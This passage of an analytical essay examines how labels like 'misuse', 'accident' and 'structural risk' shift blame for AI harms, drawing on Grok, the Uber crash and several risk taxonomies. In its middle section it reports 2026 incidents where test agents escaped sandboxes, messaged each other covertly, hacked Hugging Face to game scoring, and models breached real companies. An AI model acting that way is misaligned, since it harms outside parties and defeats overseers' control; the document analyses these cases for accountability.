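Defenders of the word "misuse" reply that the people who asked Grok to undress a stranger are to blame, because they wanted the picture and many of them must have known that she would not want it made. In their view, critics who describe these users as led astray by a badly designed product excuse deliberate cruelty and do the victims a disservice. Maitra and colleagues accept part of this. They say that they don't want to excuse individual misuse, and that lawyers who cited cases invented by a chatbot deserved their penalties.

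Blaming the user need not leave less blame for the company. Blame differs in this way from compensation, where every pound the user pays a victim is a pound the company doesn't have to pay. If a landlord gives a stranger the key to a tenant's flat without asking who he is, and the stranger robs her, the robber is no less guilty because the landlord was careless, and the landlord is still to blame for handing over the key. Even if Musk's statement that Grok acts only on request is true, X could still have failed in its own duties.

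AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* makes a related point with a story about Bob, a businessman who knowingly lets AI systems turn all the resources in the universe into thriving companies. This looks like misuse because Bob chose it, but the AI systems' strange values also shaped the result, and the technology's makers and the legislators may have left the decision to him by accident. The outcome depended on all of their choices together, so it may make little sense to trace it to one party's values.

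This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that "misuse" logically clears the company, but a weaker one to Maitra and colleagues, who worry that the public and politicians will attend to only one culprit at a time. The Grok case gives that worry limited support. X focused first on its users, but regulators were investigating the company within two weeks, and it changed its product. However, the case was unusually easy to notice, because Grok posted the pictures in public and some of them showed children. If a less famous chatbot made similar images in private, the victims might never find out, and a company that promised to punish misuse might face no further questions.

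## The claim that "accident" excuses deliberate choices

Critics of the word "accident" say it makes a harm sound like bad luck, even when somebody knew about the risk and took it for gain. AI researcher David Krueger made this argument in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a short post on the forum LessWrong. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future.

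Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because much of the harm would fall on other people. In his view, calling the result an "accident" absolves the people who researched, developed and deployed the system, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. "Misuse" doesn't fit either, because it suggests that someone intended the harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. Someone who does so is neither unlucky nor malicious. The managers who loosened the chatbot's filter in the invented case made a similar choice on a small scale.

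### The replies to Krueger

Several people who answered Krueger disagreed with him about what "accident" means. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, wrote that people get blamed for accidents all the time. His example was a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives through the front door of an IKEA. Byrnes added that when a child says breaking a vase was an accident, the parents will probably reply that the child should have been more careful. President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its name, and it still found plenty of fault.

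Rohin Shah, who later led the work on DeepMind's safety paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural", the word Krueger preferred, sounded more like an excuse. Erich Grunewald cited the engineering sense of "accident", recalling the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's definition as roughly "unplanned and undesired loss". Aircraft makers know planes sometimes crash and take the danger very seriously, but they still call a crash an accident.

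Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger and said that people in road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Byrnes partly agreed. He accepted that someone who says "it was an accident" is asking for less blame than a deliberate act would deserve, and in some circumstances for none. The two mainly disagreed about how much less blame the phrase implies.

Rob Bensinger worried instead that "accident" sounds minor. He also saw a problem with another commenter's suggested replacement, "recklessness", because a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work might decide that the warning is about somebody else.

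Krueger answered that he mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy. Byrnes asked whether he would still object if everyone replaced "accident" with a neutral phrase for an incident that the system's operators had not intended. Krueger said he would still be unhappy, partly because people who say "accident" often reason as if nobody could have foreseen the result. He offered his own experience as evidence, saying that this came up regularly but that he could not point to a specific conversation.

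Byrnes came to accept the criticism of the dichotomy itself. He described a war in which both sides use advanced AI and everyone dies in the crossfire. He wouldn't call this an accident, because the generals wanted their systems to fight, and he wouldn't necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. Another commenter, Seb Farquhar, read Krueger as describing unintended harms caused by negligence, and placed them between misuse and accident.

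Whether negligent harms count as accidents or fall between "misuse" and "accident" depends on how "accident" is defined. Krueger wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident," but anyone who uses the word for all unwanted harm can call a known side-effect a negligent accident. To call it negligent, though, someone has to find out what the company knew.

### Accidents in safety engineering

The engineering literature gives both sides some support. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI with disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They use "accident" as safety engineers do, to mean a loss event, and they see many human decisions behind such events. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that Challenger's rubber seals could fail in the cold. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new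 subsystem in the 737 MAX and did not tell pilots how the subsystem differed from the version in a military aircraft.

But Kroll and colleagues also say that people commonly take such disasters for freak accidents that nobody could have foreseen, which is close to Krueger's complaint. The way experts use "accident" may be clear to other experts and still mislead a journalist or a member of parliament.

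Engineers also have their own reason for leaving blame out. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming, in general, that the people who run a system act in good faith on the information they have. Many accidents happen when every part works as specified, so an investigator who stops at the first person who made a mistake may miss the cause. Leaving blame out is a good way to prevent the next accident, but it doesn't settle whether a particular manager should have acted on a warning.

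### How unclear cases become unintentional

Someone who classifies hundreds of incidents rarely knows what the managers knew, but still has to assign the unclear cases to a category. Mia Hoffmann acknowledges this difficulty in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. She started with more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on news reports, and derived six mechanisms from recurring patterns in the events between a system's deployment and the harm.

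| Mechanism | Intentional? | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| AI misuse | Yes | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users clone celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems | Yes | An attacker changes what the system does | Users trick a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
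| AI failures | No | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | Police arrest the wrong person after a faulty face match |
| Failures of human oversight | No | A person and a machine fail as a team | Staff accept bad results from voice-recognition software |
| Integration harm | No | A working system does damage in the setting where somebody put it | Scheduling software gives shop workers erratic hours |

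That first set of incidents was not a random sample, and the database had grown by over 50 per cent since the work began. Hoffmann therefore sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still fitted.

Hoffmann says that intent is a spectrum. Some harms are plainly deliberate and others are unforeseeable, but many come from negligence or even from "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". She can't classify these edge cases with certainty without knowing how the developer or deployer made its decisions, which outsiders generally can't see. She therefore assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

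Online marketplaces including Naver and Amazon India faced accusations of rigging their search results to favour their own products, and Hoffmann treats this as harm by design. Starbucks used scheduling software that cut costs but left employees with unpredictable hours and incomes. She calls this integration harm, because the company probably did not introduce the software to cause hardship. She is likely right about the motive. But if Starbucks managers saw what was happening to their staff and kept the software for the savings, they made the kind of choice that Krueger was writing about, and "unintentional" would be a poor description of it.

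In the random sample, Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. For 48 incidents, she could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. The counts overlap because one incident can involve several mechanisms. She concludes that most incidents come from unintentional mechanisms, though her rule for unclear cases may account for some of that majority.

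The rule is fair to companies, since a researcher shouldn't accuse anyone of recklessness without evidence. But a company can benefit from keeping its decisions private. If nobody outside the company knows that its managers ignored a warning, researchers classify the harm as "unintentional", and a reader who sees only the totals may think the researchers established that it was.

Hoffmann doesn't treat the category as an excuse. She says the 89 failures suggest that AI systems remain in use for tasks they cannot yet reliably perform, and that developers and deployers are much less likely to carry out expensive tests when no law requires them. One of the failures involved an algorithm in Arkansas that set home care hours for people with disabilities and miscalculated them for more than 19 per cent of those people. People kept complaining, but neither the agency nor the supplier found the error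 until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

### The moral crumple zone

People may find someone to blame even when no one caused harm deliberately. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the person nearest to an automated system when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, an operator who had little real control takes the blame, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

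Partly automated cars are an obvious case. The driver has to watch the road for long periods without doing anything and then take over immediately when something goes wrong, which people are bad at. According to Hoffmann, the US road safety regulator found many crashes in which the car had handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. Although the driver was in charge at the moment of impact, the regulator also considered earlier causes and attributed drivers' inattention at least partly to the manufacturers' design choices.

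Another of Hoffmann's cases concerns an English test that immigrants to the UK took for their visas. The testing organisation used voice recognition to catch people who sat the test for somebody else, and over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before a result became invalid. Reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas as a result. The reviewers made the final decisions badly, but the organisation had also given them a tool that flagged nearly every recording, and evidently never checked the overall results.

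Hoffmann classifies both examples as "failures of human oversight". She discusses the biases of the people involved, the pressures on them, and the design of the systems, but the category's name alone could easily suggest that the driver or the reviewer was the problem.

Elish's idea complicates the complaint about the word "accident", because a company may gain as much when people think somebody else was at fault as when they think nobody was.

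### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three AI developers disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. All three did so publicly, regardless of what the law required them to report. Their statements let readers compare what people had decided beforehand with what the companies said afterwards.

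OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open connection to the internet. They escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat.

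Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, so it was an accident in the sense used here. But OpenAI's staff had chosen several of the conditions. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards that protect its public products, because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do. That is a sensible reason to switch off refusals, since testers learn little about how well a model can attack software if it refuses to try.

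The same reason is less convincing for monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff should not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI already had a system that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the current version of the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

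Other conditions were unplanned. Some of the tasks were impossible, which METR says the test's makers had not intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among those 198.

Then there were the warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates:

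- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to this same cybersecurity test. They found that agents were communicating and getting around the network's limits, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and began to fix it.
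- On 7 July, the tests resumed. Agents were on the public internet again the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. If so, the case does not fit Krueger's argument, because they did not knowingly accept the risk to speed up research. It looks more like Challenger, where people in one part of an organisation knew of a danger that the organisation as a whole failed to act on. Negligence, in the everyday sense, describes this better than bad luck or a deliberate gamble, though the decision on 27 June to let the run continue was certainly deliberate.

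Experts disagree about how foreseeable the attack was. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, titled her post about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from test environments or faking results. OpenAI could have seen a problem on 27 June without predicting an attack by 700 agents together, which few people would have predicted. Its responders already knew by then that agents in this test were doing things they should not have been able to do.

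### What OpenAI called it

OpenAI first called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its August technical report described "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which sounds much like bad luck. OpenAI was more critical of itself in the accompanying blog post, where it called the event a "warning shot" that "should never have occurred" and acknowledged that it had not extended its best safeguards to all internal tests and had handled early warnings poorly.

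The technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have triggered" one. Only "should" is an admission of a failing, since "could" means just that a faster response was possible.

The blog post also refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". The phrase is accurate in that no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but it omits that people had told them to attack software and had removed many of the controls that usually restrain them.

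Some outsiders used the word "accident" and still blamed OpenAI, as Byrnes would expect. Willison (2026) used "accidental" in his headline, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and described how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

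Both the blame and the excuses rest largely on OpenAI's own account of what its staff did, because the independent evidence is mostly about the agents. METR and its partner Redwood Research had access to over a thousand agent transcripts and took no payment for the work, although METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or its planned fixes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the effectiveness of the safeguards was also out of scope.

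One reader of the report on LessWrong objected to these terms and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has. When a plane crashes, the airline doesn't choose which weeks investigators can examine. That is probably part of why "accident" doesn't sound like an excuse in aviation.

### The "misconfigured" tests at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company had asked its models to attack targets that were supposed to be fictional, but the test environment, which involved an outside testing partner, turned out to have internet access.

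Anthropic called the breaches a "configuration error", according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with its partner, not to a deliberate attempt by the models to escape. Because Anthropic was a party to that misunderstanding, this explanation leaves it with a share of the responsibility. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests, notified the organisations and urged other developers to review their own tests.

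The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but only partly explains what they did there. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that the three models behaved differently once there was evidence that their targets were real. That difference presumably comes from how Anthropic built and trained them, which no testing partner controls. It also took a review of 141,006 test runs to find the incidents, some of which dated from the spring.

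Meta's explanation was shorter and attributed the error to an outside company. In its statement of 5 August, quoted by Willison (2026), Meta said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an independent company that tests its models, had "inadvertently" let one of them online. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, a US public radio report, Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" and explained that Meta's systems had been instructed to hack something.

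Irregular's position partly resembles a moral crumple zone, since it was the party closest to the failure and Meta's statement named it. But Elish was concerned with operators who have little control, and a testing company has a good deal of control over whether its tests are connected to the internet. If Meta's account is right, Irregular deserves some of the blame. However, Meta supplied the model and used Irregular to test it, and checking that the test was isolated before telling an AI system to start hacking seems an obvious precaution for both companies.

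The explanation did not satisfy Senator Blunt Rochester, who put "misconfigurations" in quotation marks in a letter and called them "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The senator asked for federal standards on testing and containment, and for a duty to disclose such events.

In these explanations, the three companies wrote of incidents, errors and misconfigurations rather than relying on the word "accident". Those words can serve as an excuse just as well, so banning "accident", as some critics would like, would not be enough to solve the problem.

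The wording can also change when other people summarise an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents with machine-written entries, which it says do not represent its official views. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the Anthropic break-ins to a "malfunction" of the models caused by the misconfigured tests, although breaking into computers was the models' task. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes the model, rather than the test, as misconfigured, and says that this "misconfigured AI model" "unintentionally accessed" another company's computers. The entry also says that no damage occurred, but Jyoti Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the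 model had changed the other company's internal systems.

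## The structural-risk critique and the objection that it blames no one

In their 2019 essay for the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the labels "misuse" and "accident" have the same weakness. Both "tend to focus only on the last step in a causal chain", which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. The causes often go back much further, and so do the opportunities to prevent the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the labels had been useful and wanted people to keep them, but also to add what they called a structural perspective.

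### One agent at a time

The structural-risk critique is partly about remedies. Someone who thinks of a harm as misuse will try to change a malicious person's motives or take away their access to the technology. Someone who thinks of it as an accident will want the engineers to be more patient, competent or cautious. The usual policies that follow are ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the individuals at fault. All of these assume that one agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently.

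Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume the opposite, that in many situations no such agent exists. Their test is whether the risk would have stayed about the same if one actor had behaved differently. If so, the conditions everyone was acting under need attention. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

The essay's historical example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This left little room for caution, even for leaders who mainly wanted to defend themselves. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. As the essay acknowledges, historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it.

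The essay applies the idea to AI in two directions, and in one of them AI changes the structure. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track missiles and submarines, a state that feared losing them might escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI weapons. AI might also help large companies dominate their markets, or make it cheaper to collect and sell personal data.

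The structure also affects AI. Existing incentives lead people to build or deploy a system less safely than they otherwise would, and the result often looks like an ordinary accident or ordinary misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

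Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators then found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. If this is right, better cameras alone would not have solved the problem.

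The essay appeared in February 2019, when investigators had published only preliminary findings. Fortune (2018) reported that those findings covered the disabled braking but did not establish a probable cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report in November 2019. That report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the vision system was also at fault.

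The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched its label for her several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

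Uber had designed the system to hold back from braking for one second at that point, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It gave the driver no alert when this second began. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would slow down gradually and sound an alert, which it did 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking to use the experimental system.

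These details weaken the essay's claim about the brake. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was about 22 metres from impact. At the hardest braking Uber's system allowed, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop, even if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Removing the delay would probably have made the collision less severe without preventing it, unless the slower car had given Herzberg time to get clear. The system also needed to identify what was ahead sooner. Still, the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

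Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone (*The Voice*, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019)). She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that usually works. Uber had previously put two people in each car but had removed the second. It could review its drivers' behavior afterwards but rarely did.

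### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

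The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized the company's role more. According to Engadget, he called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him as saying that the mistakes of the driving system and the driver were symptoms of a deeper problem. The website Visual Expert called it surprising that the agency accepted all this and still pointed to Vasquez in its finding of probable cause.

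The NTSB would reply that it doesn't assign blame. US regulations define its investigations as fact-finding, and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. A finding of "probable cause" is therefore not a ruling on fault, though it is easy to mistake for one.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison (ABC15). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

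Vasquez, the person closest to the crash, was convicted, which resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. But she had more control than the operators Elish had in mind. She could have put the phone away, and she had several seconds to brake.

### Applying the test

The crash does not clearly pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test. If Vasquez had been watching the road, Herzberg might well have survived, so one person's behaviour did make a difference to this death. But the risk of a death like it would have been much the same on an average night with a different driver, because Uber had people supervising its cars alone, with little monitoring, in a task that causes attention to drift.

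The answer changes again if the actor is Uber. After the crash, the company put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking. It also changed its own system to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and to keep an object's history when the label changed. Uber made these changes on its own while it still had competitors, so market pressure evidently didn't make them impossible, though it may explain why Uber hadn't made them earlier.

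People who use the test therefore need to say which actor and which risk they mean. A death can depend on one driver, while the danger that she and her colleagues create together depends on their employer. The case would be structural in the strict sense only if the employer could not reduce that danger without losing its business to a less careful rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe make the weaker claim that nobody can understand or prevent crashes like Uber's without looking at the incentives. The evidence supports that, although their essay is more specific about career and market pressures than the NTSB's main findings, which describe a problem of safety culture.

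Their remedy within a country is regulation and liability that apply to all competitors. The NTSB recommended something similar. It wanted the federal road safety regulator to evaluate safety assessments from companies testing self-driving cars, and to make submitting them mandatory instead of voluntary. It also wanted Arizona to approve a company's plan for dealing with inattentive drivers before granting a permit. Rules like these would let a cautious company pay for a second driver without worrying that its rivals were saving money by using only one.

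Countries have no such authority above them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Any agreement to hold back would need a shared definition of the problem and a way to detect and punish cheating. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that rivals can sometimes make such agreements work, at least for a while.

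### A perspective or a category

Other people soon began to use "structural risk" for a third category beside misuse and accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, warned that this causes confusion. The post describes structure mainly as a perspective that can help explain any risk, including accidents and misuse. For example, misuse has a structural cause when researchers release a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and somebody else uses it to spread misinformation.

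On this view, one can ask how much incentives contributed to a particular risk, or how much changing those incentives would reduce it, but it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

The post said that the Uber crash could also be "well-described" as an accident, since the engineers had shown some incompetence. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised they were probably making the cars less safe. The commenter thought they had decided to put looking good first, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that they had no choice because their livelihoods were at stake. This objection is close to Krueger's complaint about the word "accident".

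The post's author largely agreed, saying that "can partly be described as an accident" would have been better, and had also come to doubt that the categories were much use. When something goes wrong, the cause may be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and it is often a complicated mixture of all three. One could label each case by what mostly caused it, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean. The crash supports this doubt, because it involved a distracted driver, a badly designed system and, if the essay is right, a worried team of engineers, and there is no obvious way to decide which of them mattered most.

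Another comment on the post suggested borrowing a scale from law:

- **Intent:** the person meant to cause the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knew that the harm would be a side effect.
- **Recklessness:** the person knew there was a chance of it.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known there was a chance.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

This scale is a rough version of the law, but it separates what people knew from the incentives they faced, which are easy to confuse when a harm is called "structural". It sorts people by what they knew, so an engineer who makes a change knowing it could kill someone is still reckless, even if they make it because the boss is watching. The pressure helps explain the decision and gives investigators a reason to look at the boss as well.

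### How many risks fit neither label

If structure is only a perspective, a database cannot count structural risks, but it can show how well the labels "misuse" and "accident" cover the risks that people write about. The March 2026 version of *The AI risk repository* contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. For the 1,480 risks with enough information to code by cause, it records whether the source document presented the risk as intentional.

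| Coding | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| Unintentional | An unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| Other | Intent unclear, or the risk could arise either way | 30% |

Three in ten of the coded risks therefore count as neither intentional nor unintentional. Many of them are in "other" only because the original document was vague, so the figure is not an estimate of structural risk. For one entry, the whole description is that external tools create privacy problems for applications built on language models.

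The first two rows also overstate how well the labels fit. "Intentional" includes any expected outcome, so it could cover a company that launches a product knowing it will put people out of work, which few would call misuse. The compilers recorded who or what caused each risk and when. The most common combination, a person intentionally causing harm after deployment, accounts for 18 per cent of the coded risks, and an AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment accounts for another 14 per cent. These are the textbook forms of misuse and accident, and together they make up about a third of the total.

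The repository counts risks that people have written about, so it cannot show how often the harms happen or how serious they are. One person coded each risk, with team discussion where needed, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. The compilers also warn that assigning a risk to either a human or an AI system simplifies cases where the harm comes from the two interacting.

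*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some evidence about severity. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Competitive dynamics was among the five risks they expected to cause the most severe harms in the next five years. These are forecasts, but they suggest that a scheme covering only bad users and faulty systems would omit something that many experts consider serious.

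### Does "structural" excuse everyone?

Rohin Shah raises a different problem when he complains that "structural" sounds like an excuse. The word could suggest that no one was in the wrong. At Uber, for example, the engineers could blame the chief executive, who could blame the unit's poor prospects, and Uber's rivals could blame Uber. DeepMind left structural risks largely to others because it considered them too hard for one developer to fix, but every other developer can give the same reason.

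The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered one answer, although she was not writing about AI. She set out her "social connection model" of responsibility most fully in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), published posthumously. Her best-known example is the clothing trade, where sweatshops result from the combined actions of shoppers, retailers and manufacturers, many of whom break no law and intend no harm. Young reserved ordinary blame for people who commit identifiable wrongs, but argued that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a duty to change it, which they can fulfil only by acting with others. People who have more power, or who gain more from the process, bear more of that duty.

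Applied to AI harms, this is a duty to help prevent future harm rather than a form of blame. A company that cannot end a race by itself could still support a common testing standard, publish what it learns from its failures and stop lobbying against rules that would also bind its rivals. The people who use its chatbot share the duty, but their part is much smaller because they have far less power to prevent harm.

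When everybody shares a duty, each party can wait for the others to act. Young was reluctant to blame people who did too little, but Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that someone who keeps neglecting such a duty is eventually at fault. She seems right, because otherwise a company could agree for years that the whole industry ought to change, do nothing, and never be in the wrong.

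Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy, *TASRA*, offers another answer. Its questions about accountability lead to six types of harm to society at large.

| Type | When a harm belongs there | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable for the technology | Trading algorithms from many companies interact and crash the market |
| Bigger than expected | The creators did not expect a major impact | Hate speech generated to test a filter leaks onto the internet |
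| Worse than expected | The creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk | An email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust each other |
| Willful indifference | The creators anticipated harm but did not intend it | A company keeps a profitable system despite complaints from its staff |
| Criminal weaponization | Creators outside government intended harm | A terrorist group builds a system for an attack |
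| State weaponization | Creators acting for a state intended harm | A government deploys AI in a war |

"Willful indifference" describes the managers who loosened the chatbot's filter better than "misuse", "accident" or "structural" does, although Critch and Russell's taxonomy is meant for far larger harms than the neighbour's injury. In their account, profit is often the reason for the indifference, but a company that anticipated a harm is still to blame for it. In their invented example, employees worry that an automated testing system is harming users, but it never seems a convenient time to change it. One employee arranges an outside audit. The system is too opaque to analyse and no law requires it to be intelligible, so the auditors find no fault and the company carries on. Classifying a harm as willful indifference depends on what people inside the company expected, so it has the same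 practical difficulty that Hoffmann had with her incidents.

Shah's objection still applies to the first type. *TASRA* cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe there and gives the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case, in which many companies' trading algorithms together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. *TASRA* also gives a fictional case, in which companies let AI take over more and more of their management. Those that keep humans in charge fall behind, and the automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live, and nobody can stop them. If one company had held back, only its own fortunes would have changed, so this story, unlike the Uber crash, passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

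Critch and Russell ask who should take charge of prevention in such cases. They compare the problem to lead in food. A diner can't notice the amount in any single meal, but small amounts add up to lasting harm, so a regulator has to test the food supply. They think algorithms will eventually need similar regulation, and that one or more institutions should monitor how different companies' systems interact. They leave open whether the public, government agencies, an international organisation or a professional standards body should see the results.

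## Does the label change whom people blame?

The critics claim that the words "misuse" and "accident" change whom readers hold responsible. A researcher could test this by describing the same harm to two groups in different words. Researchers have done something like this with road crashes. The recent experiments on AI mostly change the facts of the story rather than the wording, so they test something slightly different.

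### News reports of road crashes

Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, tested how the wording of a news story affects readers. Some versions focused on the person who was hit, others focused on the driver, and one linked the crash to similar crashes. Some changes were as small as adding "by a car" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed" (Rutgers Bloustein School, *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?*, 2020).

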